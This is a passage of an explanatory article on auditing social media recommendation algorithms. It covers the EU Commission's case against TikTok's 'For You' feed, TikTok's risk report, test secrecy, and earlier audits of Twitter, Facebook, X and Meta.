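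TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than the automated accounts. This is a fair response to any claim about how many users end up in a rabbit hole. It is much weaker against the claim that the algorithm can narrow a feed this far, because one account is enough to show that.

In December 2021 Finnish researchers repeated the experiment and did not find the effect. Both results may be correct. TikTok announced that month that it was testing ways to avoid recommending long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting, so the algorithm may have changed between the tests. Differences in country, language or account behaviour could also explain the conflicting results, as could chance. If one account in five falls into a rabbit hole, a test with five accounts has a 33% probability (0.8⁵) of missing the effect.

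Also at the end of 2021, *Der Spiegel* reported from internal documents that TikTok's feed held back some videos a user would probably find interesting, because a little frustration made the app more addictive. Such an algorithm would tend to produce less uniform feeds than the *Journal* described, but it would not necessarily be better for users.

In 2023, Amnesty International and two research groups set up more than 30 automated accounts that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were potentially harmful videos on that subject, roughly ten times as many as were shown to accounts without that interest. In a smaller test, people ran the accounts themselves and rewatched such videos, which made up a similar share of their feeds within 20 minutes.

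Amnesty's comparison accounts are a clear improvement, because some videos about mental health would appear in anyone's feed. The faster result by hand also suggests that rewatching is a strong signal, which fits Mosnar and colleagues' later finding that watching a video four times strongly affected a TikTok feed. But "potentially harmful" covers a wide range of videos, and some about mental health may help the people who watch them. Together, the tests by the *Journal* and Amnesty make it very likely that certain viewing habits can fill a TikTok feed with distressing videos, but they don't estimate how many teenagers have those habits.

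### The Commission's case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the DSA. Its notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, explains that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of that type the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

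*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The officials said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos and the "SkinnyTok" trend. One such video may be harmless, but officials argued that a chain of hundreds or thousands can damage mental health. A Commission spokesperson said the possible effects include anxiety, low self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

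The Commission also objects to TikTok's safeguards. It believes the "dispersion models" TikTok uses to break up series of similar videos are ineffective. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Outsiders could test the last two claims with the design Liu and colleagues used for YouTube's feedback buttons.

The findings are not final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the DSA sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok's owner, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, though past fines under the DSA have been far lower. According to The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works and its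 commitment to safety. TikTok also said users have direct and intuitive control over what they see.

The Commission has to show under Article 34 that TikTok failed to assess the risk properly, and under Article 35 that its safeguards were inadequate. Internal documents are the natural evidence for the first point, because they record what TikTok examined and what it ignored. For the second, the Commission can look at what the feed shows people who use the safeguards. That is probably why the officials did not need the algorithm itself. Because the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made anyone ill, even a final decision against TikTok would leave h, the harm per person exposed, unmeasured.

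### What TikTok's own risk assessment measures

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, which discusses repeated exposure to what the company calls "Concentrated Content". In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even if every video follows the rules.

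But the report rates this risk only as part of a wider category, which also includes overuse of the app, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. TikTok rates the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and its overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell what the rating for rabbit holes alone would be, or how TikTok arrived at it. Isola found little in the report about how often similar videos follow one another or whether they become more extreme.

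The evidence for the drop from medium-high to medium has a more basic flaw. TikTok cites how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that follow the rules. If TikTok removed twice as many forbidden videos next year, a teenager could still see as many permitted videos about sadness in a row. TikTok also reports how many people use its safety tools, but a tool can have millions of users without changing their feeds.

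A suitable measure would count repetition directly. For example, TikTok could divide each feed into blocks of 20 videos and report the share of blocks in which at least ten are on the same sensitive theme. If dispersing such videos lowered that share from 6% to 2%, that would be evidence of an effect, at least on exposure.

TikTok has been able to make such a comparison. Martin writes that, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. His feed had shown him a long run of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026. One death cannot show what the changes would have prevented, but if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with the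 other users would show how much the changes reduced exposure, which no outside audit could measure as well.

### Should a regulator's tests stay secret?

The Commission spent two and a half years developing its testing system but will not disclose the methods, because platforms could then game the tests. That concern is justified, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue for keeping an auditor's reference data private for similar reasons.

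Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to detect. The Commission's test accounts could have had any of the problems that outside audits have had, from unrealistic behaviour to likes that TikTok never registered. The figure of 20,000 videos is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts supplied them. If 20 accounts each supplied 1,000 videos, and the correlation between videos in the same feed is 0.05, the data carry as much information as about 390 independent videos. With 400 accounts and 50 videos each, the equivalent is about 5,800.

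TikTok's right to examine the evidence provides some protection against error. But if the case file describes the methods, TikTok can read them there, so keeping them secret mainly hides them from independent researchers. If the file leaves them out, TikTok cannot properly challenge the results. TikTok's short public statement doesn't help outsiders judge the results either, because it contains no figures of its own.

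The Commission could publish a good deal without making its tests easy to detect:

- the definition of each sensitive theme and the error rates of the labels
- the number of accounts, their stated ages and how long they ran
- the rule for watching, skipping and liking
- the results for control and duplicate accounts
- the full records of old accounts that it will not use again.

The Commission could withhold the network addresses, devices, registration details and timing that would identify its current accounts. Outside researchers could still repeat the study with their own accounts. The behaviour rule is the hardest item to decide on, because a platform could look for accounts that follow it. The Commission could reduce that risk by changing the rule before its next round of tests.

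Secrecy is easier to accept for ongoing monitoring than for the evidence behind a final decision. The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. If it imposes changes on this scale, others should be able to check the measurements behind them. The Commission's February 2026 findings on TikTok's addictive design rested on more familiar evidence, which it said included risk reports, internal data, published research and interviews with experts.

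### Cropped photos, job ads and political tweets

Other cases show how much a finding can change when someone measures it from inside the company. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted an image containing photos of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell. Twitter automatically cropped large images for previews, and the preview showed McConnell. Many people shared the example, and Twitter later stopped using the algorithm, according to AlgorithmWatch.

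Twitter's researchers then tested the algorithm on many pairs of portraits and published the results in 2021. They found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. The users had been right about the direction of the bias, but their most striking examples made it look much stronger than it was on average. The company could do these tests because it could run the cropping model on thousands of images without posting them. The tests covered only the traits that the researchers thought to test, and later work found that the algorithm also disadvantaged older and disabled people.

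Outside researchers produced strong evidence that Facebook showed different job ads to different groups before the company changed its system. In 2019 Ali, Sapieżyński and colleagues bought ads for several jobs and targeted them all at the same audience. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The advertisers' targeting therefore could not explain the gap.

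Users' reactions could still have explained the skew, since Facebook might have shown each ad to the kinds of people who clicked on it. To test this, the researchers made the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. Delivery remained skewed in much the same way, which strongly suggests that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures and predicting who would be interested. Black-box tests rarely reveal part of the mechanism in this way.

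In 2021 Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed another possible explanation, that men and women differ in their qualifications for the jobs. They compared ads for jobs with similar requirements, such as delivery drivers for a pizza chain and for a grocery service. Facebook showed the pizza job to relatively more men, in line with the existing gender mix in each job, whereas LinkedIn showed no such skew.

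The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads in June 2022, and Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with everyone the advertiser was trying to reach. If women make up 50% of the intended audience and 62% of the people who see the ad, the gap is 12 percentage points. By the end of 2023, the gap by sex had to be 10 points or less for at least 91.7% of housing ads with more than 300 views, and the gap by estimated race had to meet the same limit for at least 81%. An independent reviewer checks the figures. An outside finding about a few dozen ads thus led to a measure that covers almost all housing ads and that only Meta has the data to calculate.

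Twitter's study of political amplification started inside the company, which had kept a randomly chosen group of about 1% of its users on a chronological timeline since 2016. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues compared the reach of politicians' tweets in this group with their reach among users of the algorithmic timeline. The algorithmic timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied, all except Germany.

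In Britain, the algorithm amplified tweets by Conservative politicians by 176% and those by Labour politicians by 112%. The Conservatives' reach was therefore 2.76 times what it would have been on a chronological timeline, and Labour's was 2.12 times, so the Conservatives' multiple was about 30% higher (2.76/2.12 = 1.30). In Canada, the algorithm amplified the Conservatives' tweets by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%, so the Conservatives' multiple was 87% higher.

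Because the experiment randomly assigned millions of real users, it is better evidence of amplification than any set of test accounts could provide. But the researchers could not say why the right gained more, even with full access to the data. The algorithm also somewhat influenced what the chronological group saw, because its members saw retweets by people who used the algorithmic timeline. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, and the company's owner and algorithm have since changed. Later studies using test accounts also found an advantage for right-leaning posts on X, though they measured it differently.

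### What inside access adds and what it leaves out

Inside access can mean code, internal documents, logs or permission to run experiments, and each answers different questions. The code audit of X by Bekavac and Mayer shows how far code alone can take an auditor. They divided the components into four classes:

- Fully inspectable: the public code contains both the rule and its settings, as with the filter that drops posts older than 48 hours.
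- Dependent on settings: the rule is visible, but X can change its values without publishing them, as with the ranking weights.
- Interface only: the code calls an outside service, such as the model that labels posts as spam.
- Opaque: the code gives only a name, as with the list of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear.

The most important filtering and ranking decisions depended largely on components that auditors could not inspect, many of which were among the 13 missing from the public code.

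The code was still useful for deciding what to test. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of posts by paying, "verified" users by 4 when the posts were ranked for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies these multipliers, but its ranking model still receives each author's verification status. To find out how that status affects scores, Bekavac and Mayer suggest having the model score the same posts with verification switched on and off. This would be a matched-pair test inside the company, without the noise of a live feed.

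Reading code can also mislead auditors. The release contains 36 references to settings from 2023 that belong to code the current feed never runs. An auditor who missed this might accuse X of using mechanisms it had already dropped. Other code can label posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the public code to contradict that. But X's unpublished services could use the label, so the public code alone cannot rule out an effect on recommendations.

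A different weakness of experiments run with a company's help is that the company can change its system during the study. In Meta's 2020 election study, Guess and colleagues found that people on a chronological Facebook feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the algorithmic feed. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against election misinformation during the experiment, which temporarily changed the control group's algorithm. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

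Suppose untrustworthy sources usually make up 5% of the algorithmic feed and 4% of the chronological one. If emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share to 3%, an experiment in those weeks will find that it has the smaller share, although it has the larger one for the rest of the year. The randomized comparison is valid for the weeks it covers, but it doesn't show how the algorithm behaves in general. Anyone using such results needs a dated record of every change the company made to the system during the study.

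Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the work rigorous but argued in 2023 that it was no model for future collaborations, because the researchers were independent only because Meta allowed it. Company experiments in general face a related problem. AlgorithmWatch noted in 2022 that platforms are often in the best position to carry out audits, but few are credible enough for people to take the results seriously.

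Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed an arrangement in 2023 that would give auditors part of the access without handing over the code or anybody's data. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor chooses content to compare, such as two ads for jobs with the same requirements.
2. The auditor submits the content and specifies the groups of users to compare, such as men and women.
3. The platform calculates how relevant its algorithm considers each item for these users, and returns the scores for each group with a little random noise added.
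4. The auditor tests whether the scores differ between the groups.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an answer can reveal about any one person. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the platform returns the average for n people, a standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of

√2 / (n × ε)

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With 1,000 people in each group and ε = 0.1, the noise alone could shift the difference between two averages by about 0.04 in either direction. An auditor could detect a gap of 0.10 but would probably miss one of 0.02. With 10,000 people in each group, the noise shrinks to about 0.004. Privacy therefore costs the auditor a larger sample, which is easy to supply on a platform with millions of users.

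This method gives the auditor the algorithm's predictions directly, so neither competing advertisers nor the habits of test accounts can distort the result. But it misses bias that arises later, when auctions and filters decide what people see. The auditor also has to trust that the platform returns scores from the model it really uses, which occasional comparisons with live ads or test accounts would help to check.

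The yearly audits under Article 37 of the DSA could provide even deeper access. Panigutti and colleagues note that platforms must give these auditors meaningful access to their algorithms and IT systems, including testing environments. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, within rules meant to protect the auditor's independence. *Beyond the Checkbox* explains that the firms that did the first audits also worked to a general standard for assurance. An auditor working to such a standard may confirm that a company has a documented procedure for reducing repeated content without finding out how much repeated content people still see.

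Even with wide access, an auditor must decide what to measure. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch that audits done in collaboration with the platform would be the most reliable kind, but that even with full access it was not yet clear how they would work or what they would report. Risk scenarios can partly guide these decisions. For TikTok, an Article 37 auditor could give the real recommender the viewing histories of teenagers who linger on sad videos, run it with dispersion switched on and then off, and publish the difference in what the teenagers would have seen.
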